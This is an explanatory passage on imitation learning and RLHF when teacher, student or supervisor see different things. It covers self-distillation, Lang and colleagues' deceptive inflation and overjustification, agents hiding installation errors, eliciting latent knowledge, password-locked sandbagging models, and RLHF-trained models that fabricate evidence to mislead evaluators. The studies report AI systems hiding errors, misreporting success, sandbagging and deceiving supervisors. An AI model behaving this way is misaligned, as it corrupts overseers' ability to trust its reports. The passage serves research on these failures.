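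Vuorio and colleagues' simplest case has two doors, one hiding gold with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. An agent can first listen for the tiger, for a penalty of 1. The teacher knows where the gold is and opens that door, so the choice looks random to an imitator that doesn't know. The imitator therefore opens a door at random and loses 45 on average, whereas an agent that listened first would gain about 9 if listening reliably revealed the tiger. They propose inferring the teacher's goal from the demonstrations, then planning for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is. This requires a simulator and a prior estimate of the penalty for exploring, which someone has to supply because the demonstrations contain no exploration.

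Imitation can also make later training harder. In another puzzle from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a fixed ten-digit code. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and opens it. An imitator picks among those three doors at random and averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, whereas learning the code would have earned it 1. If it later tries to improve from rewards, it must first unlearn the habit of opening those doors and then find the code by chance.

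ADVISOR, Weihs and colleagues' remedy, adds a second output to the student's network and trains it only to imitate the teacher. The student follows the teacher in situations where this output closely matches the teacher's action, and learns mainly from rewards elsewhere. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d is the distance between the second output's policy and the teacher's in that situation, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. In the experiment with four doors, pure imitation scored −0.59, the best fixed mixture of imitation and rewards scored −0.17, and ADVISOR scored 1.

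### When imitation can succeed

Mammadov and colleagues note that the imitation gap and the floor on the training loss both disappear when the teacher's private information doesn't affect its action, given what the student sees.

If the condition nearly holds, small errors can still add up. Mammadov and colleagues cite a bound on the difference in total reward V between teacher and student:

V(teacher) − V(student) ≤ 2√2 · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

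Here ε limits the mismatch between the two policies, R is the largest possible reward per step, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total reward can't exceed 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, ε has to be below about one eight-millionth. This is a worst case, and a student that can recover from its mistakes will do much better. The student in the lighthouse example may not be able to, because its teacher never demonstrates recovery from a wrong turn.

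A student can sometimes match a teacher's results without copying every action. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when this is possible. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it influences, and delete the arrows that lead out of the action. The diagram alone guarantees that the student can match the teacher if and only if the student sees some set of variables Z that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. Once Z is fixed, anything else that influenced the teacher's choice must affect the result only through that choice. The student then only has to copy how often the teacher took each action for each value of Z.

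Their example is a program that learns to drive from drone films of a highway. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, which a camera overhead can't see. In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the drivers always choose correctly and earn an average reward of 1. In the films they seem to act at random, and a student that copies how often they take each action earns an average of 0.5. If the tail light influenced the drivers but didn't affect which action was right, the same student would do as well as they did, even though it would often act differently. The lighthouse fails the test because the goal's position determines both the teacher's steps and whether they succeed. Zhang and colleagues add that even when the diagram rules out a guarantee, the probabilities in the data sometimes allow imitation.

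A student with memory can infer some of what the teacher knows. Shao and colleagues describe an airline whose pricing experts know about seasonal demand that the data doesn't record. The student can infer some of this demand from past prices and sales, so its best policy is the average expert decision given the whole history.

Their example also includes operating costs that neither the experts nor the student can see. These costs shift the recorded prices and affect what happens next, so the recent history carries traces of them. A student trained by plain imitation then mistakes the effects of cost changes for the experts' decisions. This cost noise is random to the experts, but it doesn't average out for a student that sees the recent history. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise fades after k steps. They fit a policy whose average matches the average recorded price given only the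 history from at least k steps earlier, which the current noise hasn't affected. The longer the noise lasts, the less this older history helps predict the present, and the less precise the fit.

Another solution is to limit the teacher. Mammadov and colleagues train two encoders, one for the teacher's view and one for the student's, to produce the same description of each situation, which removes information that only one of them can see. The teacher learns to act from this description. In one of their mazes, an unrestricted teacher sees all the neighboring squares, while the student sees three squares ahead and has to turn around to look elsewhere. A teacher that acts only on shared information has to turn and look too. The method must keep the teacher's rewards from changing the encoders, because otherwise private information leaks back into the description. Mammadov and colleagues report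 smaller imitation gaps than with competing methods in several simulated environments.

### A language model that has seen the solution

The same problem can arise in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that is given a worked solution and scores the student's attempts token by token. Robert and Qader explain that each update makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. The size of the update to each token is roughly proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

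Suppose the student has just made a doubtful step and assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.30. The teacher, which has been given the solution, assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.05. Training the student to match the teacher makes "Wait" less likely, although the student will never see the solution and still has reason to stop and check.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much expressed doubt disappears. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted how often ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in its responses.

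| What the model sees besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop comes from shorter responses. Per thousand tokens, the count falls from about 14 to 5.

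Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses it had written while seeing the full solution, and another copy on 800 correct responses it had written without help. On AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition, the model scored 54.79 before training, 20.21 after training on the guided responses and 51.04 after training on the unguided ones. On MATH500, an easier test, the corresponding scores were 92.19, 65.52 and 90.93. Every answer in both sets was correct, so the damage came from how the model had reached them.

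The guided responses were also about six times shorter, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of having less space to work in. Kim and colleagues tested doubt more directly by adding a penalty for the ten words to reinforcement learning, which ordinarily improved the model slightly. With the penalty, responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. Doubt therefore seems to help, but the shorter responses may also have contributed to the drop.

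The effect also appears when the student learns from its own attempts. When the teacher saw the full solution, the student's accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40%. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller, but the student still scored below the starting model. Updating the teacher along with the student made the results worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

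### Evidence that it can help

Self-distillation does well in other settings, such as chemistry, where Kim and colleagues note that it shortens responses and raises scores faster than reinforcement learning does. They attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types, so a student that has practiced them has less need for doubt. The mathematics set has about 14,000 problems, and the tests contain unfamiliar ones.

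They checked this explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems the student trained on. With 128 problems or fewer, the self-distilled student soon scored well on the training problems, and its responses were as short as an eighth of the usual length. With 512, it fell behind a student trained by reinforcement learning. Performance on unfamiliar problems suffered more when the student trained on fewer problems, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts for the ones it practiced.

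Self-distillation doesn't always lower scores on unfamiliar mathematics either. In *PAST*, Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) applied ordinary self-distillation to a small Qwen3 model, and its score on AIME25, the 2025 competition, rose from 34.9 to 39.7. The paper that introduced the method reported a rise from 36.7 to 43.9, although Robert and Qader point out that 43.9 came from the best checkpoint and that training ended at 41.1. Some of the disagreement may come from the loss. Feng and colleagues used the version that trains the student to cover all the continuations that are likely under the teacher, whereas Kim and colleagues used the reverse, which favors concentrating on the teacher's most likely continuation. The models and training data also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

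The kind of help the teacher gets also matters. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five options for what help to give a separate, stronger teacher. Robert and Qader report that students scored 63.0 on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher got no help, 59.5 when it got the final answer, and 71.3 when it got hints about the steps without the working. A hint such as "look for a symmetry" changes the teacher's advice in a way the student might have worked out from the problem itself. Robert and Qader generalize this into a rule that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when working alone. The rule fits the lighthouse example, but most of the evidence comes from small models, and no study has compared all the kinds of help under the same conditions.

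### Showing less, or showing both sides the same

If too much information makes a teacher overconfident, one remedy is to show it less. Robert and Qader describe a method that first shows the teacher only half of the reasoning, which gives a target within the student's reach. It then moves that target 60% of the way towards the one a teacher with the full solution would give. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20%. Another method adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees during training, showing more when the student stalls. It gained between 0.95 and 2.33 points at three model sizes.

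In one comparison, students scored 5.27 points higher when their teacher saw a critique of the student's own attempt instead of the reference solution. A critic model wrote the critique by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones. The critique changed the teacher's advice mainly where the student had gone wrong, while the reference solution changed it throughout the attempt, even where the student was right.

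In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to remove the difference in information between teacher and student. They first counted "wrong claims", where a student asserts an answer without support and builds a derivation as if the result were already known. Averaged over five model sizes, these rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 responses during ordinary self-distillation, while accuracy fell from 59.56% to 53.24%. Such claims are far too rare to explain the six-point loss, so they are better read as a symptom than as the cause.

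Wu and colleagues then kept the teacher unchanged but showed the student its own completed attempt while it predicted that attempt, so both had a full answer in view. Late in training, the student made 45% fewer wrong claims than under ordinary self-distillation, and its accuracy was 6.22 points higher, which only returned it to about where it started. Giving both a full answer seems to have prevented harm without teaching the student much.

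Yu and colleagues found something similar. When they gave hints to only the teacher or only the student, the student improved slightly at first and then declined. When both had the hints, the decline disappeared, but the student gained less than one trained without hints. A student that practices with hints learns partly to rely on them. Wu and colleagues' full method therefore adds terms that keep the informed predictions close to those the model makes without help, and uses the student's attempts as guidance alongside the reference solutions. It averaged 57.34 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.34 for ordinary self-distillation and 54.46 for the untrained model.

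### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher that always succeeds can still transfer nothing to its student. In their example, a response is a string of T binary digits that is correct only if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 when T is 10.

The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and recommends its last digit at every position. Following this advice always produces a correct string. But at each position the student sees only the digits it has already written, which give no information about the last one. Averaged over what the student can't see, the advice is half 0 and half 1. The student already chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so training changes nothing.

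In this puzzle, unlike in the lighthouse example, the student has everything it needs. It could succeed every time by repeating its own first digit. It would learn to do this from strings the teacher wrote, since every later digit in them equals the first. But on the student's own attempts, which are mostly mixed strings, the teacher's advice cancels out. A teacher's success rate therefore doesn't predict what a student will learn from it.

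Feng and colleagues also show that the gain in value from the averaged advice equals the average of the gains from the separate pieces of advice. The value of a possible next token is the chance that the current student would reach a correct answer if it took that token and then continued as usual. In the digit puzzle, after two 1s, advising another 1 raises the chance of success and advising 0 reduces it to zero. The two happen equally often and their effects cancel, so the average gain is zero. A teacher is useful if its advice still raises the student's chance of success after this averaging.

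Their method, PAST, trains the teacher to account for this and shows it the student's whole attempt as well as the reference solution. After a correct attempt, the teacher learns to leave the student's behavior unchanged, and after a failed one, it learns to find continuations that succeed while staying close to what the student might write. With PAST, the small Qwen3 model averaged 48.4 across three competitions, compared with 42.8 for ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the attempt without training the teacher added only 0.6 points, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. The full method added only 0.8 points for a larger model, in a single run.

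Robert and Qader describe a study that judged the advice token by token, comparing the update from each token with an ideal update towards success. Advice helped mainly on failing attempts, and only about half of the tokens produced updates in the right direction. The study estimated that training on those tokens alone would make the signal 10 to 15 times better. Nobody has yet turned this into a training gain, because the measurement requires knowing how the attempt ends.

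### A teacher who knows less

Now suppose the walker's teacher sees one square to either side and the student sees the whole line. The teacher demonstrates a sensible search by walking to the right-hand end and turning back if the goal isn't there. The student can see a goal on the left from the start, but it has learned to walk right first. In the table, N is 10.

| | Teacher sees the goal, student sees one square | Teacher sees one square, student sees the goal |
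|---|---|---|
| Teacher's average steps | 10 | 19 |
| Imitating student's average steps | 91 | 19 |
| Best possible for the student's view | 19 | 10 |

In the earlier example with X and Z, both students made the same mistakes. Over many steps, though, the student of the better-informed teacher does much worse than the other student. The other student sees everything that influences its teacher, so Zhang and colleagues' criterion guarantees that it can match the teacher's results, but perfect imitation will never let it exceed them.

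A student that imitates a teacher copies the teacher's omissions and mistakes. Suppose people demonstrate how to install graphics drivers and read only the log, because they don't know about the discarded error messages. A model that imitates them learns to read the log and report success, even if it could have opened the messages. It also learns their mistaken steps, such as a fix they believe in that does nothing. If all the demonstrators share that belief, the demonstrations contain no sign that the step is doubtful.

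Inconsistent bad advice is easier to detect. Weihs and colleagues tested a teacher that gave random actions whenever the student came near the goal of a maze with lava in it. Pure imitation's score fell from 0.88 to 0.02, because a student that imitates random actions learns to act randomly. ADVISOR still scored 0.94. Its imitating output couldn't predict the random advice, so the student relied on rewards near the goal. In a maze with walls, however, the same kind of bad advice cut ADVISOR's score from 0.97 to 0.31.

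ADVISOR would not protect against a consistent mistake by the teacher. The imitating output would reproduce the mistake perfectly, so the method would train the student to follow the teacher. Any remedy that treats disagreement between teacher and student as the warning sign has the same weakness, because a less-informed teacher's habits are easy to copy.

### Guessing and withholding

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, that chatbots suffer from both problems. He described a model's knowledge as a web of facts held with different degrees of confidence, and fine-tuning as learning a small program that reads answers out of that web. The program learns to guess when people write training answers containing facts missing from the web, and it learns to withhold answers when they write "I don't know" to questions the web can answer.

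Suppose a demonstrator looks up the birth years of 100 obscure painters and writes each one down. The student knows none of them, and its best guess would be right one time in ten. Because the demonstrator never wrote "I don't know", the student learns to answer such questions with a year, and it gives 90 wrong ones. The demonstrator had no reason to admit ignorance, just as the teacher who knew where the tiger was had no reason to listen.

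In the opposite case, the student knows the answers to 100 chemistry questions, while the demonstrator knows only 40 of them and writes "I don't know" for the rest. If the student can't tell from a question whether the demonstrator knew the answer, it learns to give the right answer with probability 0.4 and "I don't know" with probability 0.6. If it then always chooses the more likely reply, it writes "I don't know" for all 100 questions.

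Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested whether a student learns to guess when its teacher knows more than it does in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more false answers that contradicted what it had known before. The wrong claims that Wu and colleagues counted are a related effect in mathematics, where students learned to write as if they had seen a solution.

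The evidence on withholding is less direct. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the models' full ability without the password. Imitating someone less capable can therefore hide an ability without erasing it. However, the researchers trained these models specifically to hide ability, and they didn't test demonstrators who honestly wrote "I don't know".

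Demonstrators can't easily fix either problem, because the right reply depends on what the model knows, which they can't see. Schulman proposed rewarding the model's own answers instead, with a lower reward for a confident mistake than for an admission of ignorance.

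## Rewarding a student on what the supervisor can see

A supervisor who rewards the student's own attempts doesn't have to demonstrate anything. The student tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earned high rewards more likely. The student can learn to search for information that an informed teacher would already have and so wouldn't look for, or to write answers that an uninformed teacher couldn't. How well this works depends on how accurately the rewards reflect the attempts' value.

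In a reward version of the running example, the student produces a piece of work, such as an installation on someone's computer. X is 1 if the work looks successful, Z still marks the cases where appearances mislead, and Y is now the true value of the work. A supervisor who sees both X and Z gives a reward of Y. A supervisor who sees only X, and believes that appearances mislead one time in five, gives its best estimate of Y as the reward.

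| X | Z | True value | Reward if the supervisor sees X and Z | Reward if the supervisor sees only X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the supervisor sees both X and Z, and the student chooses X without seeing Z. Choosing X = 1 earns a reward of 1 in 80% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The reward looks noisy to the student, which can't tell why it varies, but it averages 0.8, compared with 0.2 for X = 0. The student learns to choose X = 1, which is the best it can do without seeing Z. If Z later becomes 1 in 90% of cases, the average reward for X = 1 falls to 0.1 and the student learns to switch to X = 0. The reward equals the true value in every case, so it is right on average whatever the student does.

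Now suppose the supervisor sees only X and the student sees both X and Z. A reward of 0.8 for X = 1 is right on average as long as Z is 1 in a fifth of those cases. But when Z is 1, the supervisor gives 0.8 to work with X = 1, which is worth 0, and 0.2 to work with X = 0, which is worth 1. A student that chooses X = 0 whenever Z is 1, and X = 1 otherwise, produces work worth 1 every time but earns an average reward of 0.68. A student that always chooses X = 1 earns 0.8, so training favors it even though its work is worth only 0.8 on average.

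The damage can be much greater if the student also influences Z. All work with X = 1 earns the same reward, so training does not favor work that succeeds over work that only looks successful. If looking successful is easier than succeeding, the share of misleading cases among work with X = 1 could rise from 20% to 90%. The reward would stay at 0.8 while the true value fell to 0.1.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a similar but general account, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. Strong optimization then moves the student towards whichever is easier to produce. They apply the hypothesis to automatic checkers as well as people, since a checker that tests only the final answer scores a lucky guess the same as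 a derivation.

A student that sees less can have trouble learning even from good rewards if it has to infer the hidden state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates the state with an imperfect model and then fits a reward function to people's comparisons. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, one from the imperfect model that doesn't shrink, and one from regularization. If the state changes randomly enough for old information to lose its relevance, errors in the learner's beliefs don't pile up over time, because the expected error stays below a fixed multiple of the error added at each step.

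### What the ratings teach

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, then train the chatbot to score highly under that model. Lang and colleagues work out what the student learns from RLHF when people see only part of what it did.

Let s be a complete run of the student's work, and O(s) the part the supervisor sees. The return G(s) is the total reward the supervisor would give the run if they knew everything about it. After seeing an observation o, the supervisor assigns each possible run a probability B(s | o). These probabilities form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each run. Multiplying it by G gives the value the supervisor expects after each observation:

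(B G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

In the table's order, the values of G for the four cases of the running example are (0, 1, 1, 0). The row of B for X = 1 is (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2), so the expected value of G is 0.8. The row for X = 0 is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), so the expected value is 0.2.

Lang and colleagues assume that people usually prefer the option with the higher expected value and make more mistakes when the options are close. The probability of preferring o to o′ is

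P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(B G)(o) − (B G)(o′)]))

where β sets how consistent the choices are. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the supervisor saw the whole run. With unlimited comparisons, and if each run always produces the same observation, it therefore learns

G_obs(s) = (B G)(O(s))

up to an added constant that doesn't affect behavior. The student then trains to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, although the supervisor wants it to maximize J, the average of G.

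If the supervisor knew exactly how the student behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, the two averages, J_obs and J, would be equal for every policy, even if the supervisor observed nothing. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. The supervisor would have to revise their beliefs each time training changed the student. In the running example, a supervisor who knew that 90% of apparent successes were misleading would rate each one at 0.1 instead of 0.8.

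### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A supervisor can overrate a run or underrate it. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error as G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Averaging each over a policy's runs gives E⁺ and E⁻. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the best one, and name two failures:

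- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The student looks better by making the supervisor overrate it.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The student corrects an unfairly low impression, but at a cost that isn't worth paying.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Reporting for the full hour would inform the adviser better but leave no time to plan.

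The main theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that doesn't maximize J, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. The theorem assumes that each run produces a fixed observation and that the best policy doesn't maximize J_obs.

The proof starts from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification because J is also lower.

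| Student in the running example | True value J | Average reward J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses X = 0 when Z = 1, and X = 1 otherwise | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always chooses X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The student that always chooses X = 1 shows both failures. Its average reward is still exactly right, because the supervisor's overrating and underrating cancel out. An audit comparing average ratings with average results would therefore find nothing wrong.

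"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the supervisor's beliefs. The definition doesn't require the student to intend anything, so the theorem would apply even to a very simple program. A policy that looks better than it is can still be a good choice. Lang and colleagues give examples of an optimal policy that the supervisor overrates and a suboptimal one that the supervisor underrates.

### How suspicious a supervisor has to be

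The theorem leaves open which failure to expect. Two installation examples from Lang and colleagues show that this depends on what the supervisor believes when nothing appears in the log.

One is the graphics-driver case, in which a hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying at all. With the driver in place, the agent can try to install a second package. Success adds 10 to the return, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the supervisor dislikes hidden errors. Let h be the probability the supervisor gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent. A silent log then looks worth −h(5 + r), whereas a visible failure looks worth −5. Hiding errors pays if

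h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the supervisor must be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before the agent learns to leave errors visible. If r is 0, anything short of certainty is too little. Suppose r is 1, the installation works half the time and h is 0.5. An open attempt is then worth 2.5 on average. An attempt with errors hidden is worth 2 but looks worth 3.5 to the supervisor, so RLHF selects it.

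Making the supervisor more suspicious can also lead the agent to act badly. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 0. But with h at 0.9, the supervisor takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure and values stopping at −5.4. It values an open attempt correctly, at −3.5. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, and the agent tries an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

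In the other example, success is silent and only errors appear in the log. A successful installation adds 5 and a failure subtracts 1. The agent can request a detailed log that proves success, but the supervisor finds it tedious, so it costs r. Let p be the chance of success and d the probability that the supervisor gives to success when the log is silent. Lang and colleagues consider cases where a quiet attempt is the best choice. RLHF selects stopping without trying if

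d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

and the detailed log if d is below that value. With p at 0.5 and r at 1, the threshold is 0.3. A trusting supervisor gives the agent credit for work it never attempted, and a skeptical one pushes it to produce proof that nobody wants to read. No value of d makes RLHF select the quiet attempt. It earns the same credit as stopping when it succeeds, and less when it fails.

Lang and colleagues also trained agents in simulations of both examples over a range of beliefs and penalties. The agents that could hide errors switched behavior exactly where the formula predicts. In the other example, all but four agents matched the formula. Those four chose the detailed log where it predicts stopping.

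### Correcting for what the supervisor believed

If the trouble comes from assuming that the supervisor saw everything, a natural fix is to build the supervisor's beliefs, B, into training. When a person praises a silent log, the reward model would attribute the praise to the runs the person thought might have happened, in proportion to B, instead of to the run that did happen.

Even with unlimited comparisons and an exact belief matrix, this may not recover what the supervisor values. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ produces the same choices as the true one if and only if

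G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. B G′ must be zero, so the change averages out in the supervisor's mind after every observation. G′ must also be realizable, meaning that it comes from adding up some reward for each state the run passes through. The set of such changes is the kernel of B intersected with the realizable returns, and Lang and colleagues call it the ambiguity.

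In the running example, we could lower the value of genuine success (X = 1, Z = 0) from 1 to 0.5 and raise the value of misleading success (X = 1, Z = 1) from 0 to 2. The supervisor's expected value for X = 1 is still 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so all its comparisons stay the same. A student trained on the altered values would seek out misleading successes. The feedback can't rule out these values, because the supervisor responds the same way to genuine and misleading success.

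The same problem arises with the agent that can hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average value of these two cases. A reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still assign a very large reward to success with messages suppressed.

The silent installer, by contrast, has no such ambiguity. The supervisor can't tell stopping from quiet success, but the value of stopping can be worked out from other runs that the log identifies. Subtracting its share from the rating of a silent log leaves the value of quiet success. Values can therefore sometimes be determined from a partial view, because the parts of a hidden run may also appear in runs the supervisor can recognize.

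Lang and colleagues tested the repair with a simulated supervisor whose beliefs the training program knew exactly. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

| Situation | Best choice | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the supervisor's beliefs built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden, success 50%, h = 0.5 | Open attempt | Attempt with errors hidden | Attempt with errors hidden |
| Errors can be hidden, success 10%, h = 0.9 | Stop | Open attempt | Stop |
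| Success is silent, success 50%, d = 0.9 | Quiet attempt | Stop | Quiet attempt |
| Success is silent, success 50%, d = 0.1 | Quiet attempt | Attempt with detailed log | Quiet attempt |

Ordinary RLHF was wrong in all four cases, and the repaired version was right in three. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in one of those three, where errors can be hidden and success was unlikely, to luck. Ambiguity remains when errors can be hidden, so the feedback couldn't have ruled out a bad choice there, just as it didn't when success had even odds. The two reliable successes both come from the example without ambiguity.

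Nobody knows a real person's belief matrix, which would need a probability for every possible run after every possible log. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity. They also give an example in which a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than ignoring the problem would.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or a robot hand has grasped a ball. The value of a run is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, computed with the strengths the person believes are present. This also covers people who see everything but lack the ability to judge it,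 such as someone who reads every line of a proof and is still wrong about whether it is correct.

In an early experiment, people watched videos of a robot hand and sometimes praised it when it was only in front of the ball. If we know they believed the hand had grasped the ball, their praise correctly shows that they like grasping. So feedback can be useful even when the beliefs behind it are wrong, but we have to know what those beliefs are, and they have to vary enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when feedback determines the value of every possible run, and prove that this holds if the beliefs people form across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. If no viewer ever suspects that the hand missed the ball, for example, the feedback can't show how much viewers mind a miss.

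Since nobody has a list of the features people use, Lang and Forré also prove that a richer model can stand in for the true belief model. The richer model must be complete and able to represent every return and feedback function that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, if a linear map can translate those into human concepts. The work is theoretical, and they present this last step as a preliminary proposal.

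### Asking the student what it knows

A student that sees the hidden error could tell the supervisor about it, but training it to do so is difficult. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the system must in some sense represent what happened to the diamond, even though the video doesn't show it.

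Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple situations in which they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator finds the answer in the system's own picture of events and puts it into human terms.
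- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

Both reporters are right in every situation people understand, so they have the same training loss. They give different answers when the camera is wrong, which is when people need the answer. In the running example, suppose people label only cases where Z is 0. The true answer in those cases is X, so a reporter that computes Y from X and Z fits the labels exactly as well as one that ignores Z. On new cases with Z = 1, the two always disagree.

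Labeling mistakes make this problem worse. If people also label some cases where Z = 1 without noticing Z, they answer X, and the human simulator then fits the labels better than the direct translator does. The student copies systematic errors, as in ordinary label training, but here it may represent the correct answer and still report the supervisor's. If the supervisor sees both X and Z and labels correctly, the problem disappears, because predicting the supervisor's answer and telling the truth are the same task.

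Adding a preference for some kinds of reporter is harder than it sounds. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter if its answers are hard to predict, or if they change with the system's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a dishonest reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reflecting what the state represents.

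Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn these arguments into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable. A sufficiently capable AI that is in a position to know the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers might seem to be enough. They then prove two results about an evaluator who rewards whatever it believes to be correct:

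1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every AI that reliably earns the highest reward predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent among equally capable AIs may still produce one that predicts the evaluator.

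The second result shows that perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't apply to methods that can favor honest AIs by means other than feedback, such as examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest experiments on this but offer no solution. They assume that the AI and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, whereas Christiano and colleagues see translating between two different descriptions as a central part of the problem.

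The results also cover gaps in ability. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a person receives all of a drone's laser measurements but can't interpret them, so the drone may judge the shape and distance of objects much better than the person can.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a method would fail, not for the most probable outcome, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, large students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes and corrected others, so neither extreme describes current models well.

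### Evidence from trained language models

In the best-known experiment on misleading human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one made for the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

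| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

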